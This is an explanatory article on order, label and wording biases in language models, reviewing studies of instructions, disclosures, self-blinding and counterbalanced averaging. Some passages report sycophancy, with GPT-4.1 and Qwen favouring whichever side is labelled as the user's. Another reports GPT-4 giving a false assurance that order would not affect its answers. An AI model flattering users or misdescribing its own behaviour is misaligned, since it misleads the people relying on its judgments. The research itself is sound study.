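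Language models can do only a fixed amount of computation per token, but they do not get tired halfway through a questionnaire or have to remember options that are still in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when a default was available, which is evidence against the idea that models accept defaults for the same reason as people, to save work. Cherep and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to evaluate the default.

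People and GPT-5 both scored higher in the game when given information chosen to help people, but this doesn't establish a shared cause, because useful information helps any player who can use it, whatever that player's limitations are. The researchers revealed six numbers for free at the start, and in one condition they chose three of them using a model of human limitations. People earned 175 points with this help and 163 when all six were random, while GPT-5 earned 180 and 172. The larger biases near a tie don't establish a shared cause either, because a small push from any source is enough to change a close choice.

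Some causes of these effects in models have no obvious human counterpart. Tjuatja and colleagues found that the chat-trained versions of Llama 2 were less affected than the base models by most of the changes that bias people, but more affected by spelling errors. The two versions share an architecture, so the difference must come from the later training. Later training probably also explains the "no" bias that Cheung and colleagues found in Llama 3.1.

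The effects in people and models could still share an indirect cause. Models learn from human writing, so they may pick up habits that first arose from limits on people's effort or memory, without having those limits themselves. None of these experiments tests that.

The distinction matters to researchers who want to test a questionnaire on a model before giving it to people. Tjuatja and colleagues measured how closely each model's answers matched American public opinion and how the model reacted to changes in the questions. Two versions of GPT-3.5 matched public opinion almost equally well but reacted very differently to the changes. A model that reproduces the results of an existing poll may therefore be a poor guide to how the public would answer a reworded version.

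## Telling the model to disregard the feature

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that order and labels should not affect its answer. In March 2024, GPT-4 gave Brucks and Toubia an assurance that seemed to make even this unnecessary: "The order or labels of the sets will not influence my answer." But in their Study 1 the month before, the same version of the model, also at temperature 0, had picked B over C about three times in four.

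GPT-4 generates text about itself the same way it generates any other text, so it probably didn't examine how it chooses before giving this assurance. An impartial judge would write much the same thing. One reply can't show how often models misdescribe their own biases, but it is a good reason to judge an instruction by the answers that follow it rather than by the model's stated agreement.

### Telling the model that the order is random

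In Study 2, Brucks and Toubia tried something milder than an instruction. They told the model where the order and labels had come from.

Writers often list important things first, so a model may treat being listed first as evidence, much like a speaker's choice between two equivalent wordings. If so, it should stop favouring the first option when the prompt says the order is random, and favour it more when the prompt says the user chose the order. But if the model simply tends towards the first option or the letter B, neither statement should make much difference.

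Each prompt asked which of two words was closer to a third. The researchers kept the settings that had produced the most bias in GPT-4 (letters as labels, the "closer" question and no request for reasons) and varied the order of the words and of the letters. A third of the prompts had no added sentence. Another third ended with "I have randomized the order and labels of these two items", and the rest used the same sentence with "chosen" instead of "randomized". This gave 12 prompts for each triplet of words and, with 900 triplets in each of six categories, 64,800 queries in total. GPT-4 failed to answer 489 of them.

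| Condition | First option chosen (%) | B chosen over C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | about 64.1 | 67.30 |
| "Randomized" | 63.82 | 65.95 |
| "Chosen" | 65.00 | about 66.9 |
| All prompts | 64.29 | 66.72 |

(The two approximate figures follow from the overall rates, because the three groups were almost equal in size.)

The rates for the first option follow the order the evidence account predicts, with "randomized" lowest and "chosen" highest. But the disclosure removed only about 0.2 of the 14 percentage points by which GPT-4 over-selected the first option. For labels, it removed 1.35 of about 17 points. With more than 21,000 answers per condition, the reduction for labels may well be real, but it is far too small to be useful.

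Llama 3.1 reacted more strongly, with both statements turning its preference for the first word into a larger preference for the second. The statements give opposite accounts of where the order came from, so a model that interpreted them as intended should have responded differently to each. Perhaps any sentence about order, or any extra sentence, would have had this effect. A fourth condition with an irrelevant sentence could have distinguished between these possibilities.

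### Why disclosure helps with prices

Brucks and Toubia took the idea for Study 2 from an earlier version of Gui and Toubia (2025), *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, where a similar disclosure did help. In that research, GPT-4o-mini played a shopper deciding whether to buy one of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the regular price. In a similar survey of about 1,000 Americans, fewer people wanted a product as its price rose. The simulated shoppers became more willing to buy as the price rose to a certain point, then less willing above it.

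The model seems to have filled in facts that the prompt left out. When Gui and Toubia asked it for the price of a competing product, or what the shopper had paid last time, it gave higher numbers if the listed price was higher. This is reasonable because prices in real shops tend to rise together, so a high price may indicate an expensive shop rather than a bad deal. But measuring the effect of a price increase requires the competing product's price to stay the same.

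Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity in the prompt. It could refer to how often people buy the product when its price happens to be $5, or to how often they would buy it if someone set the price to $5. In the notation of causal inference, these are P(buy | price) and P(buy | do(price)). The right answers can differ, and when they do, a single answer must be wrong for at least one of the questions, however capable the model is.

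Saying that the price was drawn at random makes it clear that the second question is meant. With a prompt that did this, the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's purchase rates and those in the survey fell from 53 to 40 percentage points. Every model tested improved, by between 1 and more than 60 percent. However, the new prompt also made the model an expert predicting customers' choices rather than a customer, and it stated the range of possible prices, whose midpoint was the regular price. Some of the improvement may come from these changes.

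The same approach has less to work with when a model compares words. A shopper's decision depends on facts missing from the prompt, and the price affects the model's guesses about them. To judge whether one word is closer to another, the model needs no such facts, so there may be no mistaken guess for the disclosure to correct. Study 2 suggests that most of GPT-4's order bias is of this kind. (It is also possible that GPT-4 did treat the order as evidence and failed to apply the disclosure.)

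### Instructions to ignore order and labels

Zheng and colleagues, who devised the PriDe correction, told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options "have been randomly shuffled" and that it should consider them fairly. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four letters rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC, a set of school science questions. Increases this small could be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

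*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the source of a widely used prompt for model judges. (Brucks and Toubia's reference for the shuffling result mistakenly points to this paper.) The prompt asks a model to compare two assistants' answers to a question, and tells it to "avoid any position biases", to make sure that the order does not influence its decision, and not to favour certain names. The researchers then measured position bias with this prompt, using pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question.

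| Judge | Same verdict in both orders (%) | Favoured the first answer (%) | Favoured the second answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

Claude-v1 also broke the rule about names. When the researchers renamed the assistants, it favoured the first answer in 11.2 percent of cases, down from 75.0 percent, and they concluded that it had been favouring the name "Assistant A". These results show that the instruction was not enough, but not that it had no effect, because the researchers didn't test the prompt without it.

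*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with six open models. Each model scored a text from 1 to 5 by choosing among five written descriptions, one for each score. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the descriptions and estimated how much each position changed the log-odds that the model would choose the description there. The standard deviation of these five estimates measures the strength of the order bias, and would be 0 if position had no effect.

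| Change to the prompt | Order bias, relative to the standard prompt |
|---|---|
| Descriptions in prose instead of a list | 1.21 |
| Instruction to ignore the order of the options | 0.99 |
| Second scoring, after the model sees its own score from the usual order | 0.94 |
| Step-by-step check | 0.92 |
| Worked reference points at both ends of the scale | 0.66 |

Telling the models to ignore the order barely changed the average bias. Adding reference points reduced it much more, perhaps because a clearer standard left fewer close calls for the order to affect. But the figures are averages over all six models, so an instruction that reduced the bias in one model and increased it in another could also produce a ratio near 1.

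Practical advice still includes such instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests telling a judge that the order should not influence its evaluation. It also suggests stronger measures, such as judging each pair in both orders.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pairs of identical answers, with a minimal prompt that did not mention order and the option to declare a tie. The shares of verdicts for the first and second answers differed by at most 4 percentage points, and Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible. However, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that the judges of 2023 also called a tie whenever the answers were identical, but had a strong order bias when the answers were merely similar. Soumik's test therefore can't show that the newer models have improved, or that they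 no longer need an instruction to disregard order.

### Instructions to ignore race and gender

The most detailed study of such instructions, *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026), is about race and gender. It compared the answers models gave when told to ignore a fact with their answers when they had never received it.

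The study used 65 scenarios in which someone must make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. "Yes" was always the better outcome for that person. Each scenario appeared with every combination of two genders and four races, for a total of 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and used "they". The models were GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

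For each prompt, Christian and Mazor calculated the log-odds of "yes" against "no" and measured how far they were from the log-odds for the blind version. The table gives the average distance in logits, ignoring direction. A move from 50 to 73 percent is 1 logit, and a move from 50 to 95 percent is about 3.

| What the prompt asked for | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only an answer | 1.34 | 3.85 |
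| No discrimination by race or gender | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignoring all race and gender information | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The decision it would have made without knowing race or gender | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The largest distances came from the request that described the blind answer most directly.

The same instructions did reduce the differences between groups, although not completely. Both models still favoured Black applicants under all three, and Qwen's preference for women became slightly stronger under two of them. Answers can become more equal across groups while moving further from the blind answers. Suppose a model's blind log-odds for a loan are 0, an even chance. When it knows the applicant's gender, they are 1 for women and −1 for men, so the groups are 2 logits apart and each is 1 from the blind answer. If an instruction moves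 both to 3, the groups are equal, but each answer is 3 from the blind one, and the model approves 95 percent of loans. Similarly, when told to ignore race and gender, both models leaned further towards "yes" than they did when blind.

These distances don't measure how many decisions changed. Raising the probability of "yes" from 99.9 to 99.99 percent is a change of 2.3 logits, but the answer is "yes" either way. Each scenario also had only one blind prompt, so the distance after an instruction seems to combine the remaining influence of race and gender with the effect of the instruction's wording. Adding the same instruction to the blind prompts would have separated the two effects.

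Christian and Mazor also tried showing the model the original scenario and then, in the same conversation, a version without race or gender. This version was presented as the model's own rewrite, and the user asked it to consider only that text. The differences between groups were no longer statistically significant, but the answers were 3.81 logits from the blind answers in Qwen and 7.25 in GPT-4.1, further away than with no remedy.

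A second experiment tested whether models side with the user in 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about cleaning. The prompts always gave both sides' accounts in full, and only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. In GPT-4.1, labelling a position as the user's raised the model's support for it by 9.34 logits on average. When the user added "Do not be sycophantic or biased in my favor", the same label lowered support by 5.94 logits. In Qwen, the label raised support by 16.10 logits without any such instruction and by more than 11 under every instruction.

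### Asking a copy that never saw the information

A person who has read an applicant's name can't undo that, but a program can send a language model the same question without the name. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer.

The models used the tool only some of the time. GPT-4.1 called it in 24 percent of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35 percent when asked what it would have decided without knowing them. It never called the tool when told not to discriminate. Its redacted prompts to the copy never stated the person's race or gender, but up to a third of them revealed the person's gender with a pronoun.

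The researchers therefore tested separately whether a model would accept the copy's answer. They wrote correctly redacted prompts themselves and showed the model the copy's answer to them. Both models mostly adopted that answer. Under all three instructions, their answers were closer to the blind ones than with no remedy, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

The remedy was less complete for disputes. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76 percent when it didn't. Christian and Mazor interpret this as a sign that the models were sometimes "knowingly" sycophantic. A simpler explanation is that the prompt still identified the user's side, so the model was still biased when it weighed the copy's verdict.

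This method is hard to apply to order. A prompt can leave out a loan applicant's race, but it has to present two options in some order. Christian and Mazor leave this problem to future work. Separate copies of the model could each rate one option without seeing the other. But when Ebadian and colleagues had models rate research designs separately, every model did worse than when it compared them.

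### Why the instructions fail

One possible explanation is that a model can't work out what it would have answered under other conditions. Christian and Mazor cite research on hindsight bias that shows a similar difficulty in people, who misjudge what they would have expected before they knew an outcome, even when told to set that knowledge aside. The paper's own results support this explanation for race and gender, since asking the model for the blind answer failed and supplying it worked. The limitation may not be permanent, because the paper also cites evidence that researchers can train models to predict their own behaviour.

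For order and labels, this explanation is an extrapolation, because none of these studies asked a model to predict its answer to the reversed prompt. Some evidence also suggests that knowing that answer would not be enough. In one test by Xu and colleagues, the models saw the score they had given with the usual order before they scored the text again. If they had repeated it, their scores would have been the same for every arrangement of the list and the order bias would have disappeared, but the bias fell by only 6 percent. However, that first score also came from a particular order, so the models had less reason to trust it than an answer from a blind copy.

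An instruction is also a new feature of the prompt, with effects of its own. Study 2 provides direct evidence of this for order, but only in Llama 3.1, where two opposite statements reversed the bias in the same way. The shift towards "yes" in the race and gender experiment may be another example. Lim and colleagues also found that an instruction against bias could widen the gap between two framings. Even letting a model decline to choose can make its answers less consistent. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges that could answer "Equal" gave inconsistent answers across the two orders more often in six of eight settings, perhaps partly because a third answer creates more ways to be inconsistent. The effects of the instruction itself explain unpredictable changes, but not why GPT-4's order bias barely changed.

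That stability would make sense if the bias arises in processing that the instruction does not alter, such as symbol binding in the case of labels. In Study 2 the disclosure came after the two words, so the causal mask prevented it from affecting how GPT-4 processed them. But placement can't be the whole problem, because the instructions about shuffled options and in the judge prompt both came before the options, and bias remained. A model also can't ignore word order altogether, because it needs it to tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". An instruction would have to remove the influence of order on the choice alone.

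An instruction can stop a model from mentioning an idea without removing that idea from its internal state. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B tasks such as describing an arctic environment without mentioning a white bear. The model obeyed every time. Linear probes still detected the forbidden concept in its internal state, much more strongly than when the prompt had never raised it but less strongly than when the prompt asked for it. The descriptions were also slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than descriptions written without the instruction. These results are correlational, so they do not prove that the concept's presence in the internal state caused this shift.

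In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for causes by switching off attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. Some heads lowered the probability of the forbidden word and others raised it, with the strongest effects in the middle layers. They also report that a forbidden word becomes more likely just after the instruction, except in GPT-OSS-20B, where the effect was minimal or reversed. Their main measure compares the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after a long stretch of other text, but any recently mentioned word might show the same pattern.

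In both studies, the instruction itself introduces the word it forbids. Order, by contrast, affects the answer whether or not the prompt mentions it. No study in this group examined a model's internals while it was following an instruction to ignore order. The behaviour of GPT-4 and of Xu and colleagues' six models is consistent with the instruction not affecting the source of the bias, but the evidence from model internals comes from a different task.

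Finally, a model may overcorrect. GPT-4.1 clearly did so in the disputes, where telling it not to favour the user turned its bias for the user into a bias against them. Christian and Mazor also found reversals in the scholarship scenario. GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits with the plain prompt, but disfavoured them by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing their gender. This is only one of 65 scenarios, though the direction was the same for applicants of all four races.

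Two of the tests on order and labels could not have detected overcorrection, because Zheng and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used standard deviations, which measure the size of a bias but not its direction. A model that switched from favouring the first place to favouring the last equally strongly would have the same score. Study 2 recorded the direction, and GPT-4 kept favouring the first option and the letter B. Llama 3.1's switch to the second option looks more like overcorrection, but it also occurred when the model was told that the user had chosen the order, which gave the model no obvious reason to correct.

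## What averaging over prompts removes and what it leaves

Telling a model to disregard order and labels leaves most of the bias in place. A user can instead send a counterbalanced set of prompts and combine the answers.

### Cancelling a pull by reversing it

Suppose a model compares two job applicants, Rivera and Novak. On the log-odds scale it prefers Rivera by 0.2, but first place adds 0.6 to whoever is listed first, and the label B adds 0.8 to whoever carries it instead of C. The four counterbalanced prompts give very different results:

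| Rivera's place | Rivera's label | Log-odds for Rivera | Chance of choosing Rivera |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 83% |
| First | C | 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0 | 50% |
| Second | B | 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.4 | 60% |
| Second | C | 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.8 = −1.2 | 23% |

The average is 54 percent. With neither pull, the model would choose Rivera 55 percent of the time, so averaging nearly recovers the preference. (Averaging the log-odds recovers it exactly.)

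A majority vote at temperature 0 is cruder, because each prompt gives only the more probable answer. If the preference were 0.1 instead of 0.2, Rivera would win the two prompts with the label B and lose the other two. The vote would be tied despite the slight preference for Rivera.

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give a real example of a vote losing information that averaging probabilities keeps. They asked a compressed version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. The model answered A in all four rotations of the list, so each of the four options got one vote. But the averaged probabilities favored "flashlights and extra batteries", with 38 percent against 24 for the runner-up. They chose this question using a rule designed to find such cases. Over all 1,200 questions, averaging four rotations raised the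 uncompressed model's accuracy from 49.4 to 54.8 percent, and that of the larger Qwen3-1.7B from 67.4 to 71.2.

Averaging over prompts can cancel a bias only if the bias favours different applicants in different prompts. It therefore leaves the verdict attachment that Huang found and any prejudice about Rivera's name. Part of an order effect also remains if being listed first helps one applicant more than the other. If first place adds 1.0 to the log-odds for Rivera but only 0.2 for Novak, the average log-odds favour Rivera by an extra 0.4. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's "true" preference among candidates as its average over their orders. By that definition, which is a convention rather than a finding about the model, the extra 0.4 is part of the preference.

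### The vote over 32 prompts

Brucks and Toubia applied a majority vote to the data from Study 1. For each triplet, they chose whichever of Set 2 and Set 3 the model judged closer to the reference under more of the 32 prompts. They report that this selected Set 2 in 50.01 percent of cases for GPT-4 and 50.06 percent for Llama 3.1. Columbia Business School's press release presents these figures as evidence that the bias nearly disappeared.

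However, the design makes a result near 50 percent almost inevitable, because "Set 2" and "Set 3" are names for two random draws from the same list. If we swap the names, the prompt with Set 2 first and labelled B becomes the prompt with Set 3 first and labelled B, which is already one of the 32. The collection of prompts stays the same, and so does the list of countries that wins the vote. A model will therefore pick Set 2 for about half of all random triplets whatever rule it uses, even if it always chooses the list with the alphabetically earliest country. A model that always took the first option would split every triplet 16 to 16, and breaking the ties by coin toss would also give about 50 percent.

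The 50.01 percent also can't be a simple share of votes, because with 180 triplets, changing one triplet's result would move the share by 0.56 percentage points. It matches 2,724 of the 5,447 individual answers, so it may be a share of answers. That share would also be near 50 percent by design, since a consistent model that picks Set 2 as "closer" will pick Set 3 as "farther".

These figures confirm that the prompts were balanced, but they are not evidence that the combined answers were accurate. Brucks and Toubia similarly note that a coin flip would be unbiased but inaccurate. To check accuracy, they repeated the experiment with single words and compared GPT-4's answers with Word2Vec, an older program that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar lists tend to have related meanings. They report that combining the answers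 increased accuracy, but the article itself does not give the size of the increase.

They call Word2Vec a noisy proxy. The noise affects single prompts and combined answers alike, so comparing them is still informative, but agreement with Word2Vec doesn't show that the similarity judgments are correct. The exam results of Khan and colleagues are firmer evidence that averaging can improve accuracy, because those questions have known answers.

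### How often answers change, and where they land

Researchers often summarise order and label bias in one number, such as how unevenly a model's answers are spread across the option letters. Ok and colleagues proved that this number is the product of two others, so researchers can tell what a remedy has changed.

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, each in all four rotations of the options, for a total of 400 answers. On 80 questions it always chooses the same option. That option appears once at each letter, so these questions add 80 answers to each of A, B, C and D. Only the other 20 questions, whose answers flip, can make the totals uneven. If their 80 answers fall 28, 28, 12 and 12, the shares are 35, 35, 15 and 15 percent, each 10 points from an even 25. Over all 400 answers, the shares are 27, 27, 23 and 23 percent, each 2 points from even. The overall deviation is 20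 percent of the deviation among the flipped questions because 20 percent of the questions flip.

In general, let *F* be the flip rate, *K* the number of options, *g* the share of the flipping questions' answers that falls on a given letter, and *f* the share of all answers that does. Then

*f* = (1 − *F*) / *K* + *F* · *g*, so *f* − 1/*K* = *F* · (*g* − 1/*K*).

Taking the standard deviation (SD) over the letters gives

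pooled SD = flip rate × positional skew,

where the pooled SD is that of *f* and the positional skew is that of *g*. Here the skew covers only the questions that flip. The identity needs no answer key and holds for any set of orders that puts every option in every place equally often.

The model in the example has a pooled SD of 2 points, from a flip rate of 20 percent and a skew of 10 points. A model with a flip rate of 10 percent and a skew of 20 points would have the same pooled SD, but it would change its answers half as often and lean more heavily towards certain letters when it did.

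Ok and colleagues measured both factors in 41 open models on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. More accurate models flipped less often. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.95 with flip rate and −0.33 with skew. The skew instead followed the model's prior over the letters. Dividing out this prior reduced the skew, while dividing out the same prior with its letters scrambled increased it.

The two factors can also change independently when the prompt changes. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering MMLU questions. Its flip rate fell only from 54.7 to 53.3 percent, but the standard deviation of its accuracy across the positions of the right answer fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points. More than half of its answers still depended on the order of the options, so judging by the standard deviation alone would greatly overstate how much reasoning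 reduced order bias.

### Correcting the letters or combining the orders

Ok and colleagues used these factors to compare two kinds of remedy. PriDe adjusts each answer separately by dividing out an estimated prior, while aggregation combines answers from different orders. For aggregation, they used the reversal product, which multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reversed order and selects the option with the largest product.

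The table covers the benchmarks with at least three options. The changes in flip rate and skew are geometric means. The accuracy range shows how much accuracy varies with the letter of the right answer. The next column gives the share of model pairs whose ranking on a benchmark changed between rotations.

| Remedy | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy range (points) | Rankings that changed (%) | Accuracy (points) | Same wrong option every time (points) |
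|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 16.7 | 15.4 | | |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | 15.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | 10.6 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | 10.6 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and the reversal product have similar accuracy ranges, but only the reversal product made many of the unstable answers stable. With PriDe, 3.5 percent of questions stopped flipping and 2.7 percent started. With the reversal product, 15.9 percent stopped and 0.9 percent started. This difference probably explains why only the reversal product made the rankings more stable.

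Stable answers can still be wrong. About two in five of the questions that stopped flipping under the reversal product settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that option most often across the different orders, so aggregation mostly reinforced existing errors.

Accuracy can still rise. A question that the model gets right in one order out of four counts as a quarter of a point, so if averaging settles on a wrong option, the score falls by only that quarter. If the model gets a question right in two of the four orders and averaging settles on the correct option, the score rises by half a point.

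### How many orders are enough

*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) describes three common sets of option orders: all possible orders, the rotations, and the original order with its reverse. The number of prompts they require grows at very different rates as options are added.

| Options | Prompts for all orders | Prompts for rotations | Prompts for the list and its reverse |
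|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 720 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 | 2 |

With two options, all three sets are the same. With more, the smallest set leaves some biases untouched. Reversing a list of four swaps A with D and B with C, so a preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels. But a preference for the two outer letters over the two inner ones remains, because an option at A moves to D and keeps its advantage. Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences of both kinds to the models' scores. The reversal product completely removed the steadily declining preference but not the preference for outer letters.

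Rotations put every option in every position, which cancels any fixed preference for a position, but they keep the options in the same circular order. In the rotations ABC, BCA and CAB, B comes directly after A unless the list starts with B. If A gains from preceding B, B from preceding C, and C from preceding A, the total effect is the same in every rotation, so averaging cannot reduce it. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, call this pattern a precedence cycle.

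They recommend a different set with the same number of orders, known as a Williams design. For four options, one such set is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each option appears once in each place, every option directly follows every other exactly once, and each order's reverse is also in the set. Yuan and Yuan compared rotations with Williams designs on seven open models, using six-option questions. After averaging, rotations left 4.5 to 13.5 percent of the variation caused by order, and Williams designs left 2.0 to 6.6 percent. The gain in accuracy was much smaller, at 0.69 points on average, and missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

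For most users, the number of prompts probably matters more than the exact design. Yuan and Yuan also had models pick the best of four replies to a request. Qwen3.8-27B was right 83.9 percent of the time when it saw the replies in one order, 85.2 percent with an order and its reverse, and 87.8 percent with the four Williams orders. Gemma-4-31B was right 82.2, 84.4 and 85.2 percent of the time, so most of its improvement came from the second prompt.

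Checking an average with the same orders that produced it can also give false reassurance. The rotations miss precedence cycles whether a researcher uses them to average answers or to test for order bias. Ok and colleagues found that about one in ten questions with stable answers across the rotations had answers that changed under another balanced set of four orders. When Khan and colleagues averaged over four rotations, then over the four rotations of the reversed list, the two averages gave different answers for 19 percent of questions in Qwen3-0.6B and 15 percent in Qwen3-1.7B.

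### Wordings have no complete set

A researcher can average over all 24 orders of four options but can't list every equivalent wording of a question, so an average over wordings depends on which ones the researcher includes. Suppose a model supports a policy 80 percent of the time under one style of wording and 40 percent under another. Three prompts in the first style and one in the second give an average of 70 percent, while the opposite mix gives 50 percent. Choosing the prompt that performs best doesn't solve this either, because, as *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) points out, it finds only the best of a limited and arbitrary set.

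Averaging over an incomplete set of prompts can still help. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen large language model scores*, Thelwall (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B rate the quality of 2,780 research articles using 58 similar prompts, and found that averaging the scores from equivalent prompts could improve the results. But unlike counterbalancing the order of options, this averaging doesn't guarantee that each option gets every advantage equally often.

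Instead of averaging, researchers can report how much the result varies. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes the specification curve, which lists the defensible ways to analyse a question and shows the range of results they produce. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) applied the method to anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, wording and question, the effect ranged from reversed to stronger than is usual in people. An average would hide that a researcher could have found either result with a reasonable-looking experiment.

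Crainic, Yee and Koh presented a version for prompts in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (ICML 2026). They asked six models to answer three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies survey as Democratic or Republican voters would. They varied the model, the description of the voter, the framing, the system instructions, the temperature and the number of worked examples. The full grid had 2,592 specifications, and the analysis covered 600.

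The direction of the difference between the parties was the same in 95 percent of specifications for two of the questions and 83 percent for the third. The factor that most affected the answers varied by topic. On gun control, framing accounted for 16 percent of the variance and the choice of model for 6.5 percent, but the choice of model mattered most on the other two questions. A researcher who had tested only those two questions might have concluded that framing was a minor concern.

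Even so, a result that holds across many prompts can be wrong in all of them. On the questions Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the models' gap between the parties was 1.7 to 2.2 times the gap among real voters. Averaging over the specifications removes differences between them, but it can't correct an exaggeration that most of them share. Crainic and colleagues also propose a standard for reporting these choices, so readers can at least see which prompts produced a result.

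### Comparing two job candidates

Brucks and Toubia accept that a full factorial set of prompts is often impractical, but argue that it is probably worthwhile for decisions such as hiring and diagnosis. At a minimum, they recommend balancing order and labels. For two candidates, this takes the four prompts in the table about Rivera and Novak, which a simple program could send automatically.

The user should keep all four answers, not just the winner. Rivera can be the recommendation after winning in all four prompts or after winning in two and tying in one, but the first result justifies much more confidence. Sending each prompt more than once also helps, because an answer may change at random, as some of GPT-6.1 Sol's exam answers did.

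If changing the order changes the choice more often than this random variation does, the user should treat the result as a near tie or a sign of uncertainty, and decide on other grounds. In Ok and colleagues' data, when a question whose answer flipped was compared with a stable one, the flipped question had the smaller gap in probability between its top two letters about 85 percent of the time.

A stronger bias can flip choices that are further from a tie. In the example, the order and label biases add up to 1.4, so at temperature 0 the choice between Rivera and Novak could flip even if the model would otherwise choose Rivera almost 80 percent of the time. A flip also doesn't prove that the candidates are equally good. Claude Opus 4.6 often flipped in Tampered ML, although one design in each pair was meant to be flawed. For a hiring manager, a flip means that this comparison gives little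 reason to prefer either candidate, and that someone should read both applications again.

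## Whether any prompt can be neutral

Comparing Rivera and Novak took four prompts because any single prompt has to list one applicant first and label one of them B. Brucks and Toubia conclude from problems like this that "there is no such thing as a neutral prompt". Whether they are right depends on what "neutral" means.

### The argument

Their reasoning has roughly three steps:

1. Every prompt that offers a choice has some order, some labels and some wording.
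2. Each of these features can change a model's answer.
3. So no single prompt is neutral.

They add that looking for one best prompt "may be a futile exercise", partly because the least biased of their 32 prompts differed between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

The idea comes from Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008), which compares arranging choices to designing buildings. In a passage reproduced in Thrive Global's *The Cafeteria*, they say that neither kind of architecture has a "neutral" design. Doctors who describe treatments and officials who lay out ballots are choice architects, though most don't realize it. Sunstein repeats the point in Verfassungsblog's *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), arguing that it is pointless to wish choice architecture away because it is inevitable.

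The word "can" makes the second step weak, because a feature that can change some models' answers to some questions may not affect the answer a particular user gets.

### Unavoidable influence still leaves a choice

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging by arguing that influence is unavoidable. If every cafeteria layout affects what children eat, it makes little sense to object to one layout for influencing their choices.

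Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes a 2010 reply by Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch. They accept that shaping a choice must be permissible when nobody can avoid it, but they see an important difference between accidental and deliberate influence. Someone who arranges a choice to get a particular result imposes their will on the chooser, they argue, even if an accidental arrangement would have influenced the chooser just as strongly. Hausman and Welch also distinguish arrangements that distort a decision further from those that leave it no worse. Some rules, such as cooling-off periods, counteract hasty decisions without pushing people towards either option.

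In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) defend a narrower version of the original claim. They call it trivially true that influence is inevitable, but deny that nudging is. Their main argument concerns what the choice architect knows. Carolyn, a cafeteria manager, can predict how every available layout will affect her customers. James, an equally knowledgeable manager, inherits a nearly identical layout and leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles see no moral difference between them, because both knew what the layout would do and could have changed it. Bill knows the effect of only one layout, so he could have avoided steering anyone by choosing a different one.

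Hausman and Welch's worry about the chooser's autonomy does not easily apply to a model, but the point about knowledge still does, because other people depend on the model's answer. A recruiter who knows that a model favours the first applicant and leaves a friend at the top of the list is in James's position.

As with other choice architecture, some prompts distort answers more than others. GPT-4's order bias was slight when the options were labeled with letters and strong when they were labeled with symbols. Neither kind of prompt was free of bias, but a user who wanted to limit order bias had good reason to prefer letters.

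### Four senses of "neutral"

The argument gives different results for different meanings of the word:

| Sense | What it requires | Can a single prompt meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless | The prompt has no order, labels or wording | No |
| Inert here | Changing these features would not change this model's answer to this question | Yes, often |
| Inert everywhere | Changing them would not change any model's answer to any question | No, if it lists options |
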